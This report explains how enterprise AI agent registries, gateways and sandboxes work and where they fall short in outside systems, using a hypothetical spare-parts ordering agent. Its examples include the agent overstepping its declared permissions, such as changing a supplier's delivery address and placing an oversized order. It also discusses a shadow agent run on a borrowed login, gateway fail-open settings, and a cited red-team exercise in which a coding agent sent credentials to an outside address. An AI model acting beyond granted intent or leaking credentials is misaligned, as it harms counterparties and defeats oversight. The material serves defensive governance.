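# Agent registries and sandboxes for enterprise AI agents, and their limits in outside systems

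## Which actions of a company's AI agent take effect outside the company?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. The deploying organisation is the one that runs the agent and gives it its task and access. Companies control their agents mainly with agent registries and sandboxes. An agent registry is a company's record of its agents and their owners, tools, permissions and approval status. A sandbox is an environment that limits the files, processes, credentials and network addresses an agent's code can reach.

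Registries and sandboxes operate inside the company, but much of an agent's work takes effect outside it. An agent that buys goods or answers customers has counterparties, which are people or organisations outside the company that the agent deals with or affects. It often works in external systems, which are computer systems whose data and rules are controlled by someone other than the company. An external effect is a change or disclosure that the agent's action causes outside the company. How much a registry or sandbox can govern this work depends on the mechanics of an agent's actions.

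### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. It cannot open a web page or save a record in a database, as the software vendor Octopus Deploy notes in its advice on securing agents. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools lists the steps of a task and the user carries them out, opening the calendar, sending the email and updating the customer file.

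Software can take over the user's part. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the process. The developer first gives the model a list of operations, with the name and required input format of each. When an operation fits the task, the model produces a tool call, a structured request for software to do something, such as send an email or query a database. A program around the model reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model as further input. The model then makes another call or finishes.

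The model only makes requests, and the program around it does any sending. The deploying company usually runs that program and could check each request before executing it. However, Anthropic's own servers run web searches and a few other operations, and the deploying company usually sees those requests only after they have run.

A connector is software that links an agent to a service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. The service normally requires a credential, often an access token, which lets its holder use the service within stated limits and for a stated time. Under the July 2026 version of the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), an authorization server issues these tokens, and a protected connector accepts requests that carry them. The connector's operator or a separate body may run the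 authorization server. However, MCP makes authorization optional, and some connectors use a credential already present on the machine.

That credential may be a counterparty's only clue to who is acting. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) treats an access token as a grant that traces authority back to a person or organisation with legal standing. Many companies make that authority harder to trace. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the security vendor Aembit, in which 43% of organisations relied on shared or generic service accounts for their agents and 31% said that agents sometimes operate under a human user's identity. If an agent places an order under a purchasing clerk's identity, the supplier's log will name the clerk, who may never have seen the order.

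### An agent that orders spare parts

A hypothetical food manufacturer uses an agent to keep its packing machines supplied with spare parts. When stock of a bearing is low, the agent reads the company's stock database, reads a supplier's price page, emails the supplier about delivery dates, orders 40 bearings on the supplier's portal and instructs a payment provider to pay. The model makes five tool calls of much the same form, but they differ a good deal in who controls what happens next.

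| Step | Who owns the system | Who sets its rules | Who keeps its logs | Who could reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the stock database | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Nothing to reverse |
| 2. Read the price page | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier logs the visit; manufacturer can log its own request | The page is unchanged; only the supplier can delete its record of the visit |
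| 3. Email the supplier | Manufacturer for the sending side, supplier for the inbox | Each for its own mail system | Both | No one, once the supplier has read it; the manufacturer can send a correction |
| 4. Submit the order | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier; manufacturer can keep the tool call and the reply | Supplier, by cancelling |
| 5. Instruct the payment | Payment provider | Payment provider, within financial law | Payment provider; manufacturer can keep the tool call and the reply | Payment provider while the payment is pending; after that the supplier, by a refund |

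The manufacturer fills every column only for its own database. From the price page onwards, it holds at best a partial copy of the record, showing what the agent requested and what came back. If the portal accepts the order but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the manufacturer's log shows a failed call while the supplier's log shows a valid order. If the agent tries again, it may place a duplicate order and buy 80 bearings in total. The manufacturer has to ask the supplier whether the first order went through, because its own records can't settle this.

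Reversal is also more limited than it appears in the table. A cancellation or refund is a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action that cannot be erased. The supplier may already have packed the bearings or turned away another customer for them. Whether it cancels the order, and how much it charges, depends on its contract with the manufacturer and perhaps on its goodwill.

Whether an agent reads or changes data does not determine whether its action takes effect outside the company. The agent only reads in both of the opening steps, but its visit to the supplier's price page leaves the supplier with a record of which part the manufacturer looked up. An agent that corrects a stock count in the manufacturer's own database changes data without any external effect.

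### Four kinds of external effect

Disclosing information is the easiest action to overlook because it can happen in an ordinary message. In its email to the supplier about delivery dates, the agent adds that the packing line will stop on Friday without the part. The supplier now has less reason to offer a discount because it knows the manufacturer cannot wait, and it will remember this even if the agent sends a correction the next day.

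The order makes a commitment. The supplier receives an order for 40 bearings at a stated price and starts to act on it, whether or not any employee of the manufacturer wanted 40. The law determines how far such an order binds the manufacturer, but the supplier starts to incur costs regardless.

An agent can also change someone else's data without buying anything. While logged in to the portal, it overwrites the delivery address in the supplier's customer record. The bearings arrive, but the next shipment, which another department ordered by phone, goes to the wrong factory.

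An agent can use someone's system without permission even if it doesn't alter or commit anything. Suppose the agent comes across a dealer's login in an old email and uses it only to read the trade prices that the supplier reserves for its dealers on its portal. This is still wrong because the supplier never agreed to let the manufacturer in.

A single action can have several of these effects. For example, the order commits the manufacturer, changes the supplier's stock figures and discloses what the manufacturer is short of. It still matters which effects an action has, because the remedies differ. A supplier can cancel an order and restore an address from a backup, but no one can withdraw what a competitor or a supplier has learned. Companies that deploy agents also tend to consider only some of these effects. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a law firm's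 advice to companies that buy agents, warns that an attack on an agent can lead to unauthorised transactions, to data leaving the company and to messages sent in its name. Those are mostly commitments and disclosures, which hurt the company that deploys the agent, while a corrupted customer record hurts the supplier first.

### How often agents act outside

Public figures mostly measure proxies for external effects. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, catalogued 177,436 tools on public MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. It separated tools that read or analyse data from "action" tools, which directly modify something. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, but downloads count installations and miss what an agent later does with the tool. File editing also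 counts as action, and software-related tools make up 90% of downloads, so a large part of that 65% may concern a developer's own files. The figures show a trend towards agents that change things, but they give much less evidence about whether those things belong to the company or to someone else.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls by the company's business customers and other developers. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The 0.8% figure probably understates external effects, because an order that the supplier can cancel would count as reversible, and because nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where one job can involve many file edits. Anthropic also could not see whether an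 action was real or part of a simulation.

Purchasing is the field closest to the spare-parts agent's work. Deloitte surveyed more than 1,000 US suppliers and buyers in 2026 and found that nearly 40% of business buyers already used agentic AI in purchasing. The survey supports a line of business that Deloitte advises on. *Agentic commerce*, Deloitte's report, lists the uses as evaluating products, configuring orders, reviewing contracts and benchmarking prices. Most of these happen before an order is sent, and Deloitte says that most of the businesses using agents are at the stage where agents assist people in existing workflows.

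A broader survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) had similar results. Token Security, which has an interest in selling agent security, commissioned it. According to TechIntelPro, only 13% of respondents reported fully autonomous agents, while 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones. An agent that goes from stock count to payment with no person involved therefore goes beyond common practice in 2026. But a company could easily classify the email, or a small routine order, as low-risk.

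### Three boundaries that are easy to confuse

When a company says that its agent "stayed within bounds", it may have any of three boundaries in mind.

A sandbox enforces a technical boundary around the agent's processes, which determines which files the code can open and which network addresses it can reach. For many company agents, a sandbox has less to enclose than the word suggests. Octopus Deploy notes that the tools of an agent built for shared use in a company are typically web services, separate from the model and from the program that directs it. Such an agent may act only by sending permitted requests to a server.

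The administrative boundary encloses the systems that the company manages. Inside it, the manufacturer's staff can create and close accounts, change permissions, read the full logs and restore a backup. On the supplier's portal, they are customers and can do only what the supplier allows its customers to do.

The law, the company's contracts and the permissions others have given it set the legal boundary on what the company may do. This boundary can change without any change to the software, for instance when the supplier rewrites its terms of use. Mayer Brown emphasises this boundary, saying that a company has to govern what the agent is authorised to do on its behalf as well as what the agent does. The firm suggests a written profile for each agent that lists its purpose, the systems it may use, the actions that need approval and those that are forbidden. The profile can record the manufacturer's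 own limits but cannot grant permission on the supplier's behalf.

Now suppose that the supplier's terms allow only named employees to place orders, and the agent orders the 40 bearings under the purchasing clerk's login. The sandbox permits traffic to the portal because the agent needs it to do its job. The code opens no forbidden file and contacts no forbidden address, so the action stays inside the technical boundary, and the sandbox's log would show a normal run. But the order crosses the administrative boundary, because it creates a record in a system that the manufacturer does not manage, and the legal boundary, because the supplier never agreed to orders from software.

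Other actions cross different combinations of these boundaries. If the agent's code broke out of its sandbox and onto another of the manufacturer's servers, that would be a technical failure with no external effect yet. An email about delivery dates crosses the administrative boundary but breaks no rule. An agent that reads employees' medical records for a purpose the law forbids can put the company in breach of the law without sending any data outside.

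The manufacturer therefore needs to know which of the five steps a registry or a sandbox can prevent, limit, record or undo, as well as whether the agent is registered and stayed within its sandbox. Preventing the order means keeping it from reaching the portal. Limiting it means capping it at 40 bearings, or restricting it to one supplier. Recording it lets the manufacturer show afterwards what its agent sent and under whose authority. Undoing it means returning both the supplier and its books to where they were before the order.

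## What does an agent registry record, and what can it prevent?

An agent registry has one entry per agent. Products differ in the fields they include, but a full entry for the food manufacturer's spare-parts agent might look like this:

| Field | Spare-parts agent |
|---|---|
| Identifier | agent-0417, "spare-parts buyer" |
| Owner | Head of purchasing, with the maintenance manager as deputy |
| Purpose | Keep bearings, belts and seals for the packing machines in stock |
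| Model and version | Name and version of the language model; version 7 of the agent's instructions |
| Tools | Stock database, web reader, company email, supplier's portal, payment provider |
| Data | Stock counts, part numbers, supplier prices; no personnel records |
| Permissions | Read stock counts; email one supplier; order and pay up to €2,000 at a time |
| Approval status | Approved on 2 March 2026 by purchasing and IT security |
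| Retirement | Review every six months; on retirement, cancel the agent's four credentials |

The identifier lets staff match the entry to the agent's activity in logs, which works best if the agent also has its own login. Google's agent gateway tutorial shows the registry entry for an agent that looks up contact details for DJs. The entry contains both a registry identifier and the identity the agent runs under. If the spare-parts agent uses the purchasing clerk's login on the supplier's portal, the portal's log will contain neither of these.

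The owner is the employee who answers questions about the agent and decides whether it should keep running. Some registry products have no field for an owner. Google's sample entry includes the agent's software framework, web address, creation date and a five-word description of its purpose, but not its owner or model. Oracle's AI Registry records ownership, versions, dependencies, permissions and lifecycle status.

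The model field should also give the version of the agent's instructions, since a change to the model or the instructions can alter how the agent acts. The permissions field is the easiest to misread, because writing "up to €2,000" in it does not stop the agent from placing a larger order. The portal, the payment provider or some other checkpoint that the order passes through has to enforce the limit.

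### From registration to removal

Someone can register an agent by hand, or the platform that runs the agent can create the entry. Google Cloud creates one whenever a developer deploys an agent on Agent Runtime, its hosting service for agents, and updates or deletes the entry when the developer updates or deletes the agent. On Google Kubernetes Engine, a general service for running software, the developer first has to label the program as an agent. Automatic registration records agents that a busy developer would forget to report. But it copies only technical details, so someone at the manufacturer still has to write down why the agent exists and agree on the €2,000 limit.

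A reviewer at the manufacturer might then ask whether the agent needs access to payments, whether the supplier accepts orders from software, and who deals with a wrong order at the weekend. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has a formal review process in which a record can be a draft, pending approval, approved, rejected or deprecated, according to its *Comprehensive registry migration guide*. An administrator can also set the registry to approve every submission automatically, so "approved" means that a person looked at the agent only if the company has kept manual approval on.

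After approval the agent will change, and a careful company sends significant changes back to the reviewer. If the agent orders 400 bearings instead of 40, the manufacturer will want to quarantine it while someone investigates. *Discover and inventory existing agents in Agent 365 Registry*, a guide for administrators of Microsoft's agent management product, lists options for blocking, removing or deleting an agent and for assigning it a new owner. Changing a status field does not by itself stop a running program, so a company should find out what a "block" does in the product it has bought.

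Removing an agent should include cancelling its credentials and asking the supplier to close any account the supplier opened for it. In the survey that Token Security sponsored, the Cloud Security Alliance found that only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. If a company deletes the registry entry before cancelling the credentials, it loses its list of what to cancel while the credentials still work.

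### Catalogue, identity directory and enforcement point

Vendors use "registry" for products with different functions. Some sell a catalogue, which describes agents so that people and software can find them. AWS (2026) calls its Agent Registry a "catalog and discovery layer". Leaving the spare-parts agent out of a catalogue keeps colleagues from finding it but doesn't stop it from placing orders.

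An identity directory issues the credentials that agents use to log in. Microsoft's is Entra Agent ID, part of the service that many companies already use for employee logins. Microsoft says administrators can use it to apply Conditional Access policies, which are rules on when an identity may use a service. If the manufacturer disables the agent's identity, the services that rely on the directory will deny the agent access.

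An enforcement point is a gateway that tool calls pass through. It can allow, refuse, change or log each call, and it may use the registry as its list of accepted agents and destinations.

A catalogue can't stop an agent from acting, because the agent doesn't need anything from it. A directory can withhold the credential the agent needs, and a gateway can block the requests it sends over the network.

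Google's Agent Gateway shows how a refusal works. Suppose the spare-parts agent runs on Google Cloud and its developer has configured it to send outgoing requests through the gateway. When the agent submits the order, the gateway intercepts the request and contacts a separate authorisation service. This service checks the agent's identity against the policy for that destination in the registry, then allows or denies the request. If the service denies it, the gateway blocks the request and the order never reaches the supplier. Google says the gateway also denies requests from unregistered agents and requests to unregistered destinations.

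The supplier's portal therefore needs an entry in the manufacturer's registry too, although this entry governs only the agent's route to the portal.

Whether the gateway blocks anything depends on its settings. In dry-run mode, which Google recommends for testing, it logs what it would have blocked and lets everything through. The tutorial's dry-run settings also let requests continue if the authorisation service fails to respond within a second. This is sensible for a test, but if a company kept the setting afterwards, the gateway would let requests through unchecked during an outage of the authorisation service. The tutorial also gives every agent that runs on Agent Runtime in the project access to every destination in the regional registry, so a company that copied this policy would check little besides registration.

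Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* describes a newer type of rule that can permit or refuse a single named tool, with refusals overriding permissions. A rule can also permit an unregistered destination by its web address, path and type of request, so administrators can waive the default requirement for registration. The overview lists no rule attribute that covers the amount of an order, so the manufacturer would have to enforce its €2,000 limit with a separate control that inspects the content of the request.

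Suppose a maintenance engineer builds a second ordering agent on a laptop and gives it the clerk's login for the supplier's portal. This is a shadow agent, meaning one used without the organisation's approval or without an entry in its registry. Its absence from the catalogue doesn't stop it from running. It can't access the stock database because the directory never issued it an identity, so the engineer types in the stock count by hand. The portal accepts the clerk's username and password. The gateway could have blocked the order, but the laptop's traffic doesn't pass through it.

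The manufacturer could close part of this gap if the supplier let customers log in to the portal through their own company directories. Disabling an identity in the manufacturer's directory would then also block new logins at the portal.

### The commercial registries

Microsoft, AWS, Google and Oracle all sold or announced agent registries in 2026. Microsoft used to show agents in several places, including its Entra and Microsoft 365 administration sites, and is now merging these views into Agent 365. Microsoft says Agent 365 will become the single inventory, while Entra will continue to manage identities. An administrator who looks only in Entra will miss any agent without an Entra identity. Agent 365 may also omit some older "blueprints", the templates companies use to create agent identities, until someone registers them.

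Microsoft says the inventory covers all agents that operate in an organisation, including those from other companies. Its guide for administrators describes a narrower list of all agents integrated with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office work. The product's growth may explain the difference. When Agent 365 became generally available in May 2026, Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance* announced previews that would find agents on employees' Windows computers and on rival clouds.

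AWS (2026) announced a preview of its registry on 9 April and general availability on 31 August. An earlier edition of AWS's *Comprehensive registry migration guide* gave 6 August as the date of general availability, but the current edition gives it as the launch date of the registry's new namespace, the names and addresses software uses to reach the registry. Early customers have to move their records by 30 October 2026, when AWS closes the old namespace and they lose access to anything left there.

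Oracle announced its governance features in October 2026 and expects to release the new capabilities of its AI Data Platform, which includes AI Registry, within 12 months. Oracle's product page, *AI Data Platform*, describes AI Registry as a shared inventory with access rules for different roles. Testing, policy assessment and continuous monitoring belong to a separate product that Oracle still lists as planned.

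| Product | What it finds automatically | What it can block | Its hold over agents that run elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365 with Entra Agent ID | Microsoft's own agents and those that customers build in Copilot Studio; in preview, OpenClaw agents on Windows devices and agents on AWS and Google Cloud | Individual agents; access by Entra identities; common ways of running OpenClaw on Windows | Inventory of AWS and Google agents; in May 2026 starting, stopping and deleting them was still to come |
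| AWS Agent Registry | Agents on AWS's AgentCore runtime and gateways, across a whole organisation | Approval of a record; access and traffic controls belong to other AgentCore services | Staff add a record by hand or from a web address |
| Google Cloud Agent Registry with Agent Gateway | Agents on Agent Runtime, Google's built-in agents and labelled programs on Kubernetes Engine | Requests that pass through the gateway, by agent, destination or tool | Staff register the agent by hand; the gateway's outbound mode is for agents on Google Cloud |
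| Oracle AI Registry | Oracle describes registration more than discovery, but collects tool calls and data access for agents on its own platform | Use of registered agents, by role | Staff can register outside agents, with weaker governance |

Microsoft's agent discovery started with OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own computers. Microsoft planned to add GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code, two agents that write software. At least until Microsoft supports more programs, discovery can work correctly and still miss most of the agents on employees' laptops.

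The four products have the most control over agents that run on their makers' own platforms, because the maker can see each deployment, issue the agent's identity and carry its traffic. For an agent that runs anywhere else, the maker often has only a description. Google Cloud's *Register agents* tells customers to manually register any agent that runs on their own premises, on an outside platform or on an unsupported Google service. Even agents in another Google Cloud project need manual registration unless the customer has set up a boundary that combines the projects. Google's *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes the gateway's outbound mode as a control for agents running on Google Cloud.

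Goldstuck's *Oracle AI World* reports that T. K. Anand, the Oracle executive who runs the AI Data Platform, acknowledged that governance of external agents would differ from that of agents on Oracle's platform. Anand said that companies could not prevent employees from building agents, and could only monitor the agents and turn off those that violate the rules. The manufacturer should probably choose a registry according to where its agents run. If they run in several places, it will need either several registries or one with incomplete information about some of the agents.

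### Declared, granted and used permissions

The permissions in a registry entry are declared permissions, which is what the company says the agent may do. Granted permissions are what the agent's credentials allow it to do. Used permissions are what it has actually done, according to the logs. For the spare-parts agent, the three might differ as follows in September 2026:

| System | Declared | Granted | Used |
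|---|---|---|---|
| Stock database | Read stock counts | Read every table, including production costs | Read stock counts |
| Email | Write to one supplier | Write to anyone | Wrote to two suppliers |
| Supplier's portal | Place orders up to €2,000 | Everything the purchasing clerk can do, including changes to the customer record | Placed six orders under €2,000; changed the delivery address once |
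| Payment provider | Pay one supplier up to €2,000 | Pay any saved supplier up to €10,000 | Made six payments to one supplier |

The agent has more database access than it needs and hasn't used the excess, so the manufacturer can remove the excess without affecting the agent's work. Someone has to find out whether the agent emailed a second supplier by mistake or the purchasing team asked it to compare prices without updating the registry entry.

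The address change on the portal is the most serious difference. It went beyond the declared permissions but stayed within the granted ones, so no system blocked it. The registry entry would still look correct. To notice the change, the manufacturer would need to compare the entry with a log, and the full log belongs to the supplier.

The manufacturer also has only partial control over the granted permissions on the portal. If the supplier offers only one type of customer account, the manufacturer can't get one that can place orders but not change the address. It could use a gateway to block address changes, provided that the portal handles them as a separate operation and the agent's traffic goes through the gateway.

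The gap between declared and granted permissions appears even in tutorials. Google's DJ agent has a five-word purpose, but the tutorial grants it nine roles across the project. One role lets it view all the project's data in BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets. This is harmless in a demonstration with one small dataset, but if the project also held payroll data there, the agent could read that too.

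Survey evidence suggests that agents commonly have excess access. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) gives the full results of the Cloud Security Alliance survey of IT and security staff, which Aembit sponsored. In the survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, though only 21% agreed strongly. Just 22% said they applied their access rules very consistently to agents. These are opinions, so an audit comparing the permissions agents were granted with those they used would be better evidence. Companies with good logs could run one on their own agents.

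### How an approved entry goes stale

The manufacturer approved its agent in March with a particular model, instructions and tools. Suppose the model's developer retires that version in June, and the manufacturer switches to the successor, which may interpret a blank stock count as zero and order parts that are already on the shelf. In July a clerk edits the instructions so that the agent also buys when prices are low. The agent now speculates on prices in a small way, which no reviewer considered. In August the supplier adds a function for editing customer details to its portal's connector, which gives the agent a new ability in the supplier's system without any action by the manufacturer.

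Google Cloud's registry helps with some of this by automatically picking up changes when a developer updates an agent on Agent Runtime, but the updated entry still needs a new review. The manufacturer could require a review for each new version of the model or instructions, which would be easier to organise with AWS's records because they can include a version number. It would have to turn off automatic approval for these reviews to be useful.

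The supplier's change is harder to catch because the portal's registry entry still has the right name and address. Google Cloud's *Configure IAM agent policies* notes that the system validates a destination when an administrator attaches a policy to it, rather than at runtime. Even a runtime check would only confirm that the portal has an entry, and would not detect the change in its functions.

Narrow rules offer some protection here. If the gateway permits only the tool called "place order", it will refuse the new tool for editing customer details. Changes like this are a good reason to follow Google Cloud's recommendation to name specific tools in rules instead of using wildcards. But if the supplier keeps the name "place order" and makes express delivery the default, the gateway will still let the order through, and the manufacturer will pay more for delivery.

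Google's rules can also depend on whether a tool is labeled read-only or destructive. The tool's publisher normally supplies this label, so the manufacturer would be relying on the supplier to correctly label the tools in its own connector.

A company can save a copy of each tool's description at approval and regularly compare it with the current one. This would reveal new functions and reworded descriptions, but not changes to the supplier's software that leave the description the same. The company would also need the supplier to announce those changes. Some suppliers will do this for a large customer, but a small customer may have to find out about changes from its invoices.

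### How much registries miss

A registry's coverage is hard to measure because no one can count the agents a company has failed to find. Microsoft's own registry is one of the better-documented cases. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion*, a trade publication's account of what Microsoft has said about using the product internally, reports hundreds of thousands of agents. The registry automatically collects details such as owner, lifecycle status and intended users, and has helped administrators identify agents that are ownerless, unused or duplicated. Microsoft's IT staff still check the inventory for accuracy and resolve discrepancies with the product teams, and the company acknowledges that its way of running the system is unfinished.

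Microsoft sells Agent 365, so its admissions about the product are more informative than its praise. It has direct access to the registry's developers and to most of the platforms its agents run on. If its inventory still needs correcting, a food manufacturer with agents from five vendors should expect more errors. The account doesn't include how many agents the registry missed or what share had no owner, so it is little help in estimating another company's coverage.

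Two surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance cover more organisations in less depth. The one on shadow agents received 418 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sponsored the survey, helped write the questionnaire. 82% of respondents said their organisation had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% said this had happened more than once. But 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents.

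The press release presents the 82% as the share of organisations with unknown agents running in their systems, which is a stronger claim than the survey supports. Once an organisation discovers an agent, it knows about it, and it may have found the agent because its monitoring works. Those that have found none may have none, or may not have looked. Still, high confidence in visibility seems hard to justify when so many respondents report finding agents they didn't know about.

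The survey also asked where shadow agents appeared. The most common answer was internal automation and scripting environments (51%), followed by language-model platforms, including custom tools and assistants (47%). Developers' own workflows and online software with built-in automation were each at 40%. A script on an internal server can call a language model and act as an agent without using a vendor's agent platform, so it won't appear in a registry that finds agents by monitoring its own hosting service.

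The other survey also produced a figure of 68%, but for the share of organisations that reportedly cannot clearly distinguish human actions from those of agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports 228 responses, also from January 2026, and states that Aembit helped develop the questions. In the full report, Baron writes more precisely that 32% could distinguish the two "very clearly" and 68% could not, so the 68% may include people who could tell them apart reasonably well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it, though most of them only somewhat.

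The percentages are weak evidence about companies in general because the sponsors have a commercial interest and the press releases do not explain how the researchers recruited respondents. The finding about attribution is still plausible, since many of the same respondents let agents use shared accounts or employees' identities.

### What a registry is good for

Despite these gaps, registries solve real problems. The most basic is that agents can lose their owners. An employee may build an agent and then leave the company, while the agent keeps running with credentials that no one else knows about. Microsoft's registry flags agents whose creators have left and lets an administrator assign a new owner. Without a registry, the company might not learn of such an agent until a supplier complains. Responsibility for agents is often unclear even before their creators leave. In Baron's report,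 28% of respondents said the security team mainly decided how agents log in and get access, 21% named developers, 19% named IT, and 9% said there was no clear owner.

Registries also help with audits. AWS keeps an audit trail for its registry, so a company can see who changed an entry and when. If the supplier disputes an order, the manufacturer can show that it approved the agent on 2 March with a limit of €2,000. This is evidence of what the manufacturer intended and how carefully it reviewed the agent, but it doesn't show what the agent did on the portal.

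AWS and Oracle both promote their registries as a way to avoid building the same thing twice. The security benefit is probably at least as important. Finding the approved ordering agent in a catalogue would have given the maintenance engineer less reason to build another on a laptop with a borrowed login. None of the vendors reports how much duplication its registry prevents, but Microsoft found duplicates among its own agents, which suggests that duplication is a real problem.

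A registry can also make it much faster to shut an agent down. Suppose the supplier calls on a Friday evening to ask whether the manufacturer meant to order 400 bearings. If the agent has a good registry entry, the engineer on duty can look up its owner and its four credentials. Otherwise, the engineer has to work out which program placed the order, and may disable the clerk's account and several unrelated programs in the process. Only 29% of respondents in Baron's report were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, and another 35% were moderately confident. Even with a registry, the engineer still has to revoke the credentials, and an access token that an outside service has already accepted may keep working for a while. The engineer also has to ask the supplier to cancel the order before the bearings ship.

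## What does a sandbox confine, and how?

A sandbox limits what an agent's code can reach while it runs, before anything has gone wrong that would lead someone to revoke the agent's credentials. This matters most when the agent writes its own code. Suppose the supplier replaces its price page with a spreadsheet of 6,000 part numbers. The spare-parts agent writes a short script that finds the bearing and looks up its delivery date on the supplier's portal, then runs the script on one of the manufacturer's servers. No employee has read the script, and without a sandbox it could open any file and contact any address that the agent's account on that server can.

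### One command through four checks

OpenShell, an open-source sandbox from NVIDIA, checks processes, files, network traffic and credentials separately. According to NVIDIA, a program called the supervisor starts before the agent, gives up administrator rights, applies the file rules and then launches the agent as a restricted process.

The script inherits the agent's restrictions when it starts. To open a file, start another program or use the network, any program must send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The sandbox filters these calls. If the script tries to gain administrator rights, the kernel blocks the attempt.

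Next, the script opens the price spreadsheet, which is in a folder that the manufacturer has listed as readable. It couldn't open the payroll folder, which isn't on the list. Other sandboxes allow more reading. In Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, the agent's commands can by default read most of the computer's files but write only to project folders and temporary storage, according to Zed's *Sandboxing*. The same script could read the payroll file there, but it couldn't send the contents anywhere without network access.

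The script contacts the supplier's portal to look up the delivery date. OpenShell routes this traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards the script's requests. The proxy checks the destination, the port and the program sending the request. For some kinds of traffic, it can also check the request itself. NVIDIA says OpenShell can allow a read while blocking a write through the same interface, so the manufacturer could let the script look up delivery dates but not edit the customer record.

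The portal also requires a login. The supervisor keeps the real credential away from the agent's code and inserts it into the outgoing request.

The manufacturer can change the network and credential rules while the sandbox is running. To change the file or process rules, it has to recreate the sandbox.

File and network limits depend on each other, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret file it can read, and an agent that can write to any file could alter the system to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

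These limits hold even when the agent has accepted a harmful instruction. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving a harmful task to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The task looked routine but included sending login credentials to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, safeguards that check for conflicts with the user's intent had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only file and network limits would have prevented the leak.

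### Egress control and allowlists

Egress control restricts which network traffic may leave a sandbox. It usually uses an allowlist, which permits traffic to listed destinations and blocks everything else.

By default, the commands that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on a user's computer have no network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings, one that turns network access on and one that restricts it to listed destinations. A company that turns on only the first gives Codex access to the whole internet. With both on, Codex blocks every outside destination until someone adds it to the list. An entry can cover a single host or all of its subdomains, and a rule that blocks a destination always overrides one that allows it. For its own staff, OpenAI allows the destinations it expects Codex to need, blocks those it doesn't want Codex to reach, and requires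 approval for unfamiliar ones.

Lists of names have a weakness, because computers connect to numeric addresses and whoever controls a name can later point it to a different address. Codex looks up the address first and blocks names that lead to private networks, but OpenAI acknowledges that this reduces the risk without removing it. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox that looks up each name once, at the start, and keeps to that address. This is safer, but if the supplier moved its portal to another server during a run, the agent would lose its connection.

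Encryption also limits how finely a proxy can filter. The proxy can check which host the script is contacting, but not which page or operation it is requesting, unless it decrypts the traffic. For that, the programs in the sandbox have to accept a certificate that permits decryption. Wang and Zheng made decryption optional. Without it, the manufacturer's proxy couldn't distinguish a delivery-date lookup from an order for 400 bearings on the same portal. Data can also leave through a permitted destination, even if the list is well chosen.

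### Three strengths of isolation

All of these checks work only if the script can't bypass them. How hard they are to bypass depends mainly on how much access the agent's code has to the host, the computer that runs the sandbox.

The lightest method restricts an ordinary process with operating-system rules. Apple's Seatbelt does this on macOS, and bubblewrap does it on Linux. A mistake in the rules could expose the user's files. The agent's code also shares a kernel with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in the kernel could expose the whole machine. Sandlock uses this method too, and Wang and Zheng state that it doesn't protect against kernel flaws.

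A container gives a program its own set of files and processes but normally shares the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in virtual machines, points out that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. gVisor, a tool from Google, intercepts the container's system calls and handles them in its own kernel, which runs as an ordinary program. The agent's code would have to break through that kernel before it could attack the host's.

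A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. It shares the host's hardware through a hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware between machines. Code inside would have to find a flaw in the hypervisor to get out. Many agent services use a microVM, a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly. Amazon's Firecracker is a common choice.

| Isolation | What it shares with the host | What a failure would expose | Cost in speed | Cost in usefulness |
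|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules (Seatbelt, bubblewrap) | The kernel, and often most files for reading | The user's files, or the whole computer | About 30 ms to start with bubblewrap | Low, since the agent works on the user's own files with the user's own programs |
| Container with gVisor | The host's kernel, behind gVisor's layer | The server and the other containers on it | About 200 ms to start; slower file access | Some programs don't run properly |
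| Virtual machine | Hardware, the hypervisor and any shared folders | The host computer | About 100 ms to start for Firecracker; a full desktop machine has to boot | The agent can use only the files that someone shares with it |

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, who report benchmarks only for Sandlock and for Docker, a popular container system. Their figures for the other tools are approximate, but they suggest that stronger isolation doesn't always mean a slower start, since a microVM appears to start faster than gVisor.

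*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, has more detail on gVisor. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and reading a file from start to end took 20% to 40% longer. The model itself needed 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each response, so users of a typical office agent would hardly notice the difference. An agent that compiles software all day would probably slow down more.

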